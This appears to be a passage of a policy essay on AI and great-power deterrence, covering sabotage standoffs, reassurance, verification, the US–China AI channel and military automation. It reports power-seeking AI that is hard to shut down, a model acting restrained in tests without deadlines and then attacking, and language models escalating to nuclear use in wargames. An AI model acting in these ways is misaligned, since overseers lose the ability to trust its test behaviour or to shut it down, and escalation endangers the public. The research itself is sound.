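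Hendrycks and Khoja answer mainly that the threat of sabotage can slow and redirect a project even if it doesn't stop it. Their choice of what should trigger sabotage suggests a better answer. If rivals object only to a recursion, a state that avoids one can keep using AI in its economy, laboratories and armed forces. Holding back would then harm the state much less than being attacked. The size of that difference depends on whether anyone can tell a recursion from ordinary progress, which Abecassis doubts.

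The state must also believe that its rivals will leave it alone if it complies. Suppose that sabotage does a state 100 units of harm, and that rivals make the errors in the earlier example, attacking nine out of ten real bids and one out of ten harmless projects. A state then expects 90 units of harm if it makes a bid and 10 if it holds back, so the threat gives it an incentive of 80 units to hold back. If its rivals attack half of all harmless projects, that incentive falls to 40. Routine covert sabotage of the kind Abecassis saw in the exercises would weaken deterrence in this way, because both sides would suffer it whatever they did.

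Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China attacks American AI projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably agree to slow down too, which would make a deal easier for the United States to accept. If only the United States slowed down, it would give up its lead and get nothing in return. Abecassis adds that neither country seems content with its present position, so each may be tempted to test how far it can go.

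Wildeford and Delaney write that a government that refused to accept the standoff could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify its projects and hide their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and an understood escalation ladder. Rehman and colleagues expected two states watching each other this closely to end up with a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

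### Using the time

If MAIM worked, it would only postpone superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can verify each other's behaviour well enough to replace the standoff with something more stable. They think governments won't build inspection systems without a strong reason, and that the danger of sabotage would give them one.

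Whether the time is worth the risk depends on how people use it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a joint slowdown that leaves both countries powerful, and an American race to superintelligence that China doesn't stop. Suppose a future dominated by the United States is worth 100 and one shared with China is worth 80, provided that people keep control of AI, while nuclear war and loss of control are both worth 0. A race with a 50% chance of keeping control is then worth 50, and a slowdown that raises the chance to 70% is worth 56. With these values, MAIM is the better choice if its chance of leading to nuclear war is below about 11%.

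These numbers are invented, and someone who valued a shared future as highly as an American one would accept a greater risk of war. But the example shows that the case for MAIM depends heavily on the extra time making AI safer. Unless the slowdown raised the chance of keeping control to at least 62.5%, MAIM would be worse than racing even with no danger of war.

*Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a balance in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage could buy time, but may also reward power-seeking AI, meaning systems that tend to gain resources and influence over others. This seems plausible, because during a long standoff each government would need AI to find hidden projects, break into foreign networks and keep its own systems running under attack. The systems that did this best might be those good at gaining access and resisting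 interference, and those abilities would make them harder for their owners to shut down.

A standoff could still leave people safer than a race, because developers in a race would have less time for testing while they automated research. But some of the work done in the years gained would go into building AI for the standoff itself rather than into safety.

### More than two states

Most of the debate assumes that only the United States and China matter. Delaney points out that Russia may have a stronger reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because Russia, unlike China, can't hope to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state in Russia's position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders in AI or stealing their best models.

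Under some proposals, an international body would control the computing power used for the most advanced AI, and both it and each member country would keep some ability to disable a project that broke the rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a simpler version, a joint off-switch. No government would then have to threaten sabotage alone, and smaller countries would have some protection against both superpowers.

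When more states are prepared to sabotage a forbidden AI project, it is more likely that at least one will stop it, but also that at least one will attack a harmless project by mistake. If five states acted independently and each had a 50% chance of stopping a forbidden project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 97%. But if each also had a 10% chance of wrongly attacking a harmless project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 41%.

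A voting rule could reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the off-switch works only if at least three of the five states agree, and each state recognises a real bid 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. The group would then catch about 99% of real bids and wrongly shut down a harmless project less than 1% of the time. For this to work, members would have to give up acting alone, which would be hard for a nuclear power that believes its survival is at stake. They would also have to reach their judgements separately. If all five relied on the same American satellite pictures and the same informants, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and voting would do very little to reduce errors.

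## Can reassurance, resilience or agreements prevent war where threats do not?

Threats of retaliation work best against attacks that are large and easy to trace, but an attack on an AI project may be neither. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND compares threats with two alternatives. A state can protect its AI industry so that attacks are likely to fail, or reassure its rivals so that they see less need to attack.

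Protection is expensive because there is so much to protect. An attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or the models themselves, or kill or corrupt the people who build them. The defender pays for security whether or not anyone attacks, and its AI work slows down, while the attacker can choose whatever remains unguarded. Some attacks are also cheap enough to be worth trying even when they are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a hacking attempt costs the attacker 1 and success would be worth 100. Defences alone will deter it only if they keep the chance of success below 1%.

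Threats of retaliation could remove the remaining incentive to attack if the victim could tell who was responsible. Suppose the attempt has a 10% chance of success, so its average net value is 9. If retaliation would do 50 units of harm to the attacker, the attacker will hold back only if it thinks the chance of being caught and punished is above 18%. If it puts that chance at 5%, the harm would have to exceed 180, and it may not believe that anyone would respond so harshly to a failed training run. This is why Mueller thinks covert attacks are so hard to deter by punishment, though he finds some consolation in the fact that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

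The threat of retaliation in kind might also fail to deter a state that is losing the AI race, because that state might accept the loss of its own data centres in order to destroy its rival's better ones. Nuclear weapons discourage a large attack on American or Chinese infrastructure, but neither country would use them in response to an attack below some uncertain threshold.

Protection and threats can support each other. If better security cuts the chance of success from 10% to 5%, the expected value of an attempt falls to 4, and the same retaliation is enough to deter it when the chance of being caught is 8%. Other measures conflict. A state can't fortify its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals, and sharing technology makes a rival less suspicious but more capable. Mueller is therefore drawn to measures that interfere little with the rest of the strategy, such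 as spare capacity and better methods of tracing cyberattacks.

Reassurance changes what a rival expects if it doesn't attack. Japan went to war with the United States, a much stronger enemy, in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would become hopeless if they waited. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders thinking the same if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

He doesn't expect reassurance to achieve much between Washington and Beijing in the near term, because reputations change slowly and foreign audiences can nearly always find some action that confirms their suspicions. But he also thinks it would be a mistake to plan as though the two countries' present hostility will last forever, especially for people who expect everything else to change very quickly.

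### A promise that has to outlast a power shift

Patell and Guest examine an especially difficult promise, that the United States would not use advanced AI to threaten another state's survival even if it could easily do so. They call using AI this way "trampling" and the policy of not doing so "restraint". They don't see restraint as a favour to adversaries, and they note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning.

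The expected power shift creates an acute commitment problem. Other states can still hurt the United States, so its behaviour today is poor evidence of how it would act if they couldn't. Financial penalties also become less effective, because a sum that seems enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times over with the help of AI.

American intentions could also change, so a rival could trust everyone now in the White House and still be afraid. Presidents leave office, and a president who sincerely opposes domination might think differently once it became possible. If each new president had a 10% chance of being willing to dominate other countries, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the next five would be.

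### What costly signals can and can't show

A state loses nothing by giving private assurances, so they are weak evidence of its intentions. Patell and Guest look for signals that expose the sender to a loss, using a classification from research on how states show resolve. A simplified version of their model shows how the signals differ. In it, domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and a preventive war would leave either of them 30 worse off. The rival can't tell which United States it faces and will attack unless it is reassured.

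**Tying hands** means arranging to suffer a loss only if one breaks the promise. For example, the United States could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, knowing that breaking the pledge would damage its reputation. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain 100 from breaking the pledge and lose 20 from the damage to its reputation. It would make the pledge, wait until it had the advantage, break its word and come out 80 ahead. The pledge binds it only if the damage is at least 100. The damage would probably be smaller than that, because American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them.

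Congress could make a first strike politically harder by passing a law that gives it a say before any such strike. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without congressional approval. A 2014 bill, which never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording might not cover a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which could involve no troops and be over the same day.

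**Sunk costs**, such as the expense of mobilising an army, are paid immediately and can't be recovered. They can signal resolve but not restraint. In the example, a restrained United States would pay up to 30 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 130 because it would also get its chance to dominate. The aggressive country would match anything the restrained one was willing to spend, so the rival couldn't tell from the spending which one it faced.

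**Installment costs** are costs a state must pay later, whatever it does in the meantime, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory. They fail to reassure for the same reason as sunk costs: an aggressive state would keep paying until it was ready to act.

**Reducible costs** are costs that a state incurs at the start but can recover by behaving in a particular way. A government that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the cost if it fights, because fewer of its people die. To signal restraint, a state needs to incur costs that it can recover by not attacking. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States trampled on anyone's interests, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

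Chips make a good deposit because the United States could use them even if the host never returned them. If the deposit were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait to recover it and then attack. But the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, valued at 100 in the example, and a country with advanced AI might be able to replace them or take them by force. Taking them by force would at least require attacking the host and the main target at the same time, before anyone could destroy the chips.

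Of the four, only tying hands and reducible costs change what an aggressive country would want to do later. Both require penalties far larger than governments normally accept.

### Removing the option to attack

The United States could try to make itself unable to attack first, rather than attaching penalties to such an attack. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler described one example, the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A country whose arsenal consisted mostly of such weapons could defend itself but couldn't strike first.

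A weapon that unlocks only when its owner is attacked would need a reliable way to detect attacks. The owner could fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could disguise a real one to keep it locked. A simpler and more robust rule would disable a missile whenever it entered a particular country's airspace, because the missile would only need to track its location. That country would still have to verify that nobody had removed the lock or built other missiles without one.

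AI systems could also be built to refuse to help attack another country, regardless of who asked. Developers can't yet make their systems refuse reliably. Even if they could, an AI that declined to design weapons might contribute to scientific discoveries that people then turned into weapons. It might also help build a successor that didn't refuse. Each generation would therefore have to pass the restriction on to the next, but a rule that nobody can remove is dangerous because people may need to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

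Reassurance can also cause alarm. A rival might conclude from new rules for secret AI weapons programmes that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think this risk is probably worth taking, because such rules would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was close.

### Certain rivals and uncertain ones

Patell and Guest doubt that their measures would fully reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and will want to use it for conquest. Many measures used together might make American restraint believable even to that rival, but probably only with great political effort and technical breakthroughs.

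They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that doubts the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a government will attack if it sees more than a 20% risk that the United States will gain such an advantage and abuse it. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, Washington has to convince it that the chance of abuse is below 20%. Now suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States will get it. The chance of facing a dominant United States is then only 25%, and the government will stay at peace as long as it puts the chance of abuse below 80%. A few credible measures might achieve that. A rival that expects to catch up eventually also needs the United States to keep its promise of restraint only until then.

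Success in AI research would remove the doubts that make restraint workable. As American systems came visibly closer to a decisive advantage, the 25% would rise and Washington would have to give stronger proof of its intentions. Arrangements such as chips held abroad and legal limits on war powers take years to set up, so work on them would have to begin while most governments still thought them unnecessary.

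### Riding out the transition

A state can make itself harder to hurt without convincing anyone of its good intentions. Frelinger and Mueller build on this in their "AGI Rideout" strategy for the United States. In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack can absorb it and still retaliate. They want the American AI industry to be able to survive an attack too, and the United States to develop counters to military capabilities that a rival might rapidly acquire through AI.

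Racing to build AGI makes national security depend on finishing first. Slowing down requires either an agreement or a willingness to be overtaken. Under the AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would prepare to avoid disaster however the race turned out and to have good options afterwards, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

The two-period model of preventive war suggests why this could help. In the earlier example, a state with an 80% chance of winning a war could be kept at peace if it expected its chance to stay above about 49%. Countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons could keep its chance above that level. An American government confident of coping with a Chinese AGI would have less reason to bomb the laboratory building it. Protecting American data centres would instead give Beijing less reason to attack, by reducing what an attack could achieve.

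However, protection could make an attack more likely while it was being built. If China thought that sabotage was its last means of stopping American domination, and saw that American projects would soon be out of reach, it might attack while it still could. The danger would be smaller if China had its own ways of withstanding American AI-enabled weapons. The United States therefore has an interest in China's resilience as well as its own, though a policy of supporting it would be hard to defend in Congress.

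Mazarr combines resilience with reassurance in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind, and prepare the whole of society for harm from AI. Preparing would mean much stronger cybersecurity, better protection for power and water supplies, and practice at working when systems fail.

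He argues that MAIM, the standoff based on threats of sabotage, misapplies the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate even after being attacked, whereas MAIM would require both countries to stay ready to strike first. Resilience would restore Cold War deterrence, because an attacker would know that its victim could still respond.

Mazarr expects the main dangers to accumulate gradually, and many of them to come from sources other than great powers, such as a small group that makes a deadly pathogen, criminals who attack a power grid, or an AI system that causes harm by itself. Sabotaging Chinese data centres would do little about most of these. Good defences would help no matter who or what was responsible, so resilience is worth having even if the risk of war turns out to be small.

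The strategy is less convincing if AI capabilities leap ahead suddenly. Mazarr accepts that a single obvious threshold could make leaders fear defeat and change their behaviour. They might then break a promise not to attack that they had made when the two countries were roughly equal. Parts of his plan also conflict. China could easily mistake heavy American investment for an attempt to win the race. He also suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would protect them from attack but make it harder for China to check that nothing threatening was happening inside.

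### When is it rational to hold back?

An agreement could go further than resilience by slowing the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple game to work out when two countries would want one. Each country chooses either careful development or accelerated development that neglects safety, and the game assumes that exactly one will reach AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c, which represents accidents, misuse, loss of control and conflict.

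Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, it comes first 80% of the time. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a low and a high shared cost.

| The country's choice | c = 10, rival careful | c = 10, rival accelerates | c = 40, rival careful | c = 40, rival accelerates |
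|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 26 | 60 | −4 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 | 44 | 20 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would each have got 60 by being careful. In this prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to be careful wouldn't help unless it changed the payoffs, because each country would want to break it.

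When c is 40, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too, since 60 is more than 44. In general, mutual restraint becomes rational when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B),

where A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second, and x is a careful country's chance of beating one that accelerates. Here the threshold is 0.3 × 80 = 24.

Even above the threshold, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should also accelerate, because 20 is better than −4. Each country therefore needs some confidence that the other will be careful. With these numbers, a country does better by being careful only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 60%. If c rose to 100, that cutoff would fall to 24%.

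Reassurance and arms control are usually separate subjects, but in this game reassurance can also make an agreement possible, without frightening anyone. If the leading country could credibly promise restraint and a share of the benefits, coming second would be less bad. Under the formula, raising the value of second place from 20 to 70 would lower the threshold from 24 to 9, so mutual restraint would be rational even if the shared cost were only 10.

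In the model, both countries see the dangers in the same way. Suppose instead that China puts the shared cost at 40 while the United States puts it at 10. The United States will accelerate whatever China does, so China will accelerate too, despite its greater fear. Abraham and colleagues list other simplifications, including that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and that neither country can gain by letting the other go first and copying the results.

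In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can keep both careful if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if both earn more in the meantime from careful development than from racing. If AGI may arrive in the next round, there is little time left to punish a country that cheats. An agreement that held while AGI seemed distant could therefore become harder to sustain as AGI approached.

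*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play. In its simplest game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. A build-up of risks to both countries, such as misuse or misaligned AI, might create room for cooperation. Shared danger is therefore important in both Root's model and that of Abraham and colleagues, though neither model can show how large that danger is.

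### What inspectors could check

Even imperfect inspections could support a deal. Say a country is 50% sure that its rival is being careful, but needs to be more than 60% sure to accept a deal. If inspectors who would catch half of all cheats find nothing wrong, its confidence rises to 67%. But if the rival could do the forbidden work somewhere else, a clean inspection would be very weak evidence that it was being careful.

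Patell and Guest divide the problem into two claims a rival would have to believe. The first is that the advanced AI systems the rival knows about lack certain dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them. The second is that no other advanced systems exist.

Large data centres are the easiest things to verify, and a government that admitted inspectors could help them keep track of its chips. Proving that no secret data centre exists is harder than confirming a known one, and would require intrusive tracking of large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

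Checking what a system can do is harder still. Methods for proving a system's capabilities to a suspicious outsider are at an early stage, and a developer that opened its systems to a foreign government might show it how to build them. Test results would also go out of date, because anyone with a copy of a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the model they had tested was still the one in use.

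Patell and Guest discuss proposed mechanisms, built into AI hardware, that might eventually help enforce agreed limits on what a system could do. These might take several years to develop, and they wouldn't stop people from using AI's scientific discoveries to make weapons in other ways. For now, governments could probably verify a limit on very large, declared data centres much more easily than a promise about how anyone will use the AI inside them.

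### The dead zone

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspecting AI is harder than inspecting most weapons. Arms control is easier when military equipment looks different from civilian equipment, as warships differ from cargo ships, and when a technology is used in only a few places. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft, which is partly why governments let them in.

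The same AI software can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and AI is spreading through both the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. To make sure that a system had no military use, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it, which would also reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Even two governments that would both gain from a limit may therefore refuse the inspections it requires. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an agency to inspect the underlying AI models as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities.

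They also expect AI to put other weapons in the dead zone. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so it could look just like an automated cargo ship. Armed forces could convert civilian drones to military use in hours by retraining their software.

Governments can sometimes make military and civilian technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles stood in remote, hardened silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground and burned liquid fuel. These choices made the two easy to tell apart, although neither government had made them to help inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe think states could deliberately create similar differences by putting military AI on separate networks, using distinctive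 hardware or adding technical markers that civilian systems lack.

### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe propose that an "AI cartel" of the leading states and companies agree on these standards. Its members would follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on everybody else. Vaynman and Volpe don't expect a universal treaty, and they doubt that one country could impose the standards, since American chip controls haven't stopped Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from building competitive models. A deal between Washington and Beijing would leave out Europe and the companies that do most AI development.

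The leading states would benefit because visible weapons deter better than hidden ones, and because they could still agree to limit a weapon later if it became too dangerous or expensive. Companies might join to win government contracts at higher prices, to avoid losing access to large markets, or to get public help with the cost of complying. Vaynman and Volpe point out that such arrangements can also protect the leading companies from new competitors. That would make the cartel easier to form, but it would not give anyone else a reason to support it.

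The obvious problem is that a government that wanted a hidden advantage would leave the marker off its military systems. A marker can show that a system is military, but its absence doesn't show that a system is civilian. Vaynman and Volpe argue that early commitments to openness make later deception harder. Iran had more trouble concealing its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

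The cartel would also do little about the main cause of preventive war. It would help states recognise AI in one another's weapons, but a government that feared a rival's superintelligence would worry about the model itself, and marked drones would not ease that fear. Vaynman and Volpe play down this fear because they expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and breakthroughs to be public. If either expectation is wrong, the cartel would regulate the less dangerous part of the competition.

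### The US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a much more modest form of cooperation. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two governments had recently held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The next day, at the end of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents.

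*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both the American and Chinese published texts, which differ slightly. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue" and says "in November 2026". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording but said that it respected it.

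The United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither government explained how it would work. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had given no start date and that it was still unclear which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely incident was an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise earlier in the year. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which were serious enough to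 pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

A channel like this could prevent one kind of war, which starts when a government mistakes an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese power station, a prompt explanation from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating. But a government that had ordered such an attack deliberately could send the same explanation. The channel could even give covert saboteurs a new excuse, making their attacks even harder to punish. To be convincing, a government would probably have to help stop the damage and hand over technical records, which might reveal how its most advanced systems worked. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

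The dialogue had progressed slightly by November. On the 10th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance it when they met in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. He described the exchange as still to come and the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up.

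None of this limits what either country may build or gives either the right to inspect the other's data centres. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree to, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought that talking could help both governments understand the risks. That understanding could matter more than the hotline, because in the payoff table restraint becomes rational only if both countries put the shared cost of racing above the threshold. Comparing test results is one way for them to find out whether they agree about that cost.

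## Does handing military decisions to AI make deterrence more likely to fail?

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 can prevent a war only if leaders have time to use it. Armed forces are handing more of their work to AI, which can watch for attacks, recommend responses and, in some weapons, choose targets without human approval. Deterrence relies on each side weighing the consequences before it acts. If software does part of that weighing badly, or too fast for anyone to check, two countries could start fighting even though neither government has decided that a war is worth the consequences.

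### Less time to check a warning

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may leave less time to respond when something goes wrong. Time matters in a crisis mainly because it lets people recheck their first judgment.

Suppose a government puts the chance of an attack in the next hour at 1%. Its warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only 50%, because real attacks are rare. If a second, independent system with the same error rates confirms the alarm, the chance rises to 99%. If the second system finds nothing, the chance falls back to 1%.

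In the earlier example of a nuclear crisis, a state that would lose 20 cities by waiting and 2 by striking first had reason to attack once it saw a 10% chance of an enemy attack. It would attack as soon as the first alarm sounded, and half the time its enemy would have launched nothing. If it could wait for the second system, it would hold back after 99 out of 100 false alarms.

AI could take those minutes away by helping an enemy find targets and plan strikes faster, but it could also give some back by analysing the second set of readings sooner. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that AI models can absorb more data than people and process it faster. Pruet and colleagues add that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts, and they see possibilities for better diplomacy. A leader who learned within two minutes that an alarm was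 false would be much less dangerous than one who had to guess.

The best argument that AI could stabilize a crisis is that faster analysis gives leaders more time to decide. Nothing in the technology rules this out, but it works only if leaders use that time to deliberate. If commanders use the faster analysis to strike sooner, each side has to fear a quicker attack, and both may end up with less time than before.

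A RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single new technology rarely causes deterrence to fail, although the risk grows when several technologies together worsen an existing source of conflict. AI might be hard to treat as a single technology, because it can speed up surveillance, planning and attack at the same time.

### When machines answer machines

Speed is most dangerous when two automated systems respond to each other. Suppose each side's software answers every hostile act with one 20% more forceful. After ten responses, the force used is about six times the starting level, and after 20 it is about 38 times. Governments would have almost three weeks to stop this escalation if each response took a day, but if each took a second, they would have only 20 seconds, which is too short for leaders to call each other.

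If each response is 20% weaker than the one before, the incident dies out, and responding faster only ends it sooner. So speed doesn't cause escalation by itself, but it removes the chance to correct software that overreacts.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists the fear of "flash wars" among the common arguments that AI is destabilising. The fear is that two armies could get into a spiral like the one in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes. Prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but two armies would have no exchange above them to impose a pause.

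To prevent accidental escalation, a government could program its forces to respond to each hostile move with a weaker one. But an enemy that discovered this setting could deliberately keep applying pressure, knowing that every response would be weaker than its own last move.

Some safety rules avoid this dilemma. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, in which experts considered safety protocols for drones and uncrewed ships. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the protocols even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. Keeping a drone at a safe distance from other vessels sacrifices no significant military advantage, and it prevents some collisions that automated systems might otherwise escalate.

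### Missed signals and missing crews

Governments in a crisis often communicate by moving forces. If a navy pulls its ships back 50 miles to show that it wants to talk, a diplomat may recognise the gesture. Software that assesses threats may record only that the ships have moved out of range, or classify them as probably regrouping. If the other side then follows the software's recommendation to advance into the gap, the navy that pulled back will be in a worse position than if it had stayed.

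Uncrewed weapons also change what a government risks by using force. National security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried that AI would make going to war less politically damaging and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. That would make peace more fragile. In the bargaining model, when the two sides expect to lose less by fighting, a smaller disagreement about who would win can rule out a deal.

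Replacing soldiers with machines may also weaken a promise to defend an ally. American soldiers stationed in South Korea deter an invasion partly because their deaths would make it very hard for Washington to stay out of the war. The loss of a few hundred drones would put much less pressure on a president to fight.

However, the same indifference can stop a crisis from growing. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, explaining that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make small clashes more common but less likely to escalate. Their effect on the risk of a major war depends on how often those clashes kill someone.

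### RAND's game of thinking machines

RAND explored these questions with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). According to Yuna Wong, who led the work, the game was set in a future where China dominated its region (*The Serious Side of Gaming*, RAND, 2020). The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous weapons.

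The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that no player had intended. The fighting grew until people died, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". The researchers had wondered whether robots might only destroy one another, without anyone caring much.

Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much freedom their systems had to act. An enemy would find a software setting much harder to see than a mobilised army. The tactic is also risky, because a government that gives its weapons more freedom has less control over what happens next. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

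RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that others may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a sign of weaker commitment. Both findings can be true if allies care mainly about how many weapons are present while enemies care about who would die. One exploratory game can't settle the matter, because it shows one way automated forces could escalate by accident but not how likely that is.

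### Language models as heads of government

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders. Copies of the same model ran fictional countries that could negotiate, build up arms or attack, in scenarios that included an invasion and a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally chose severe violence or nuclear weapons.

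The researchers found no pattern that would have predicted when this would happen. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback, and no company would sell such a model as a military adviser. The models tested are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful for its method, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted to test whether models respect legal and moral limits in war.

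### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, gave newer models a more demanding version of the task. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

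On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received descriptions of them without numbers.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how far each model went.

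| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so a single game changes these figures by seven percentage points. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. In one of those games, it had ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets". A state that escalates to the level just below all-out war, intending to stop there, could still end up in all-out war by accident.

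Nuclear threats and attacks usually did not make an opponent back off. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath he could observe, and the other side de-escalated after only 25% of them. After actual nuclear use, the figure was 18%. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, and the mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position.

GPT-5.2 played far more aggressively when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches against other models. Based on its earlier restraint, its opponents predicted more of the same until it attacked. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have judged it safe.

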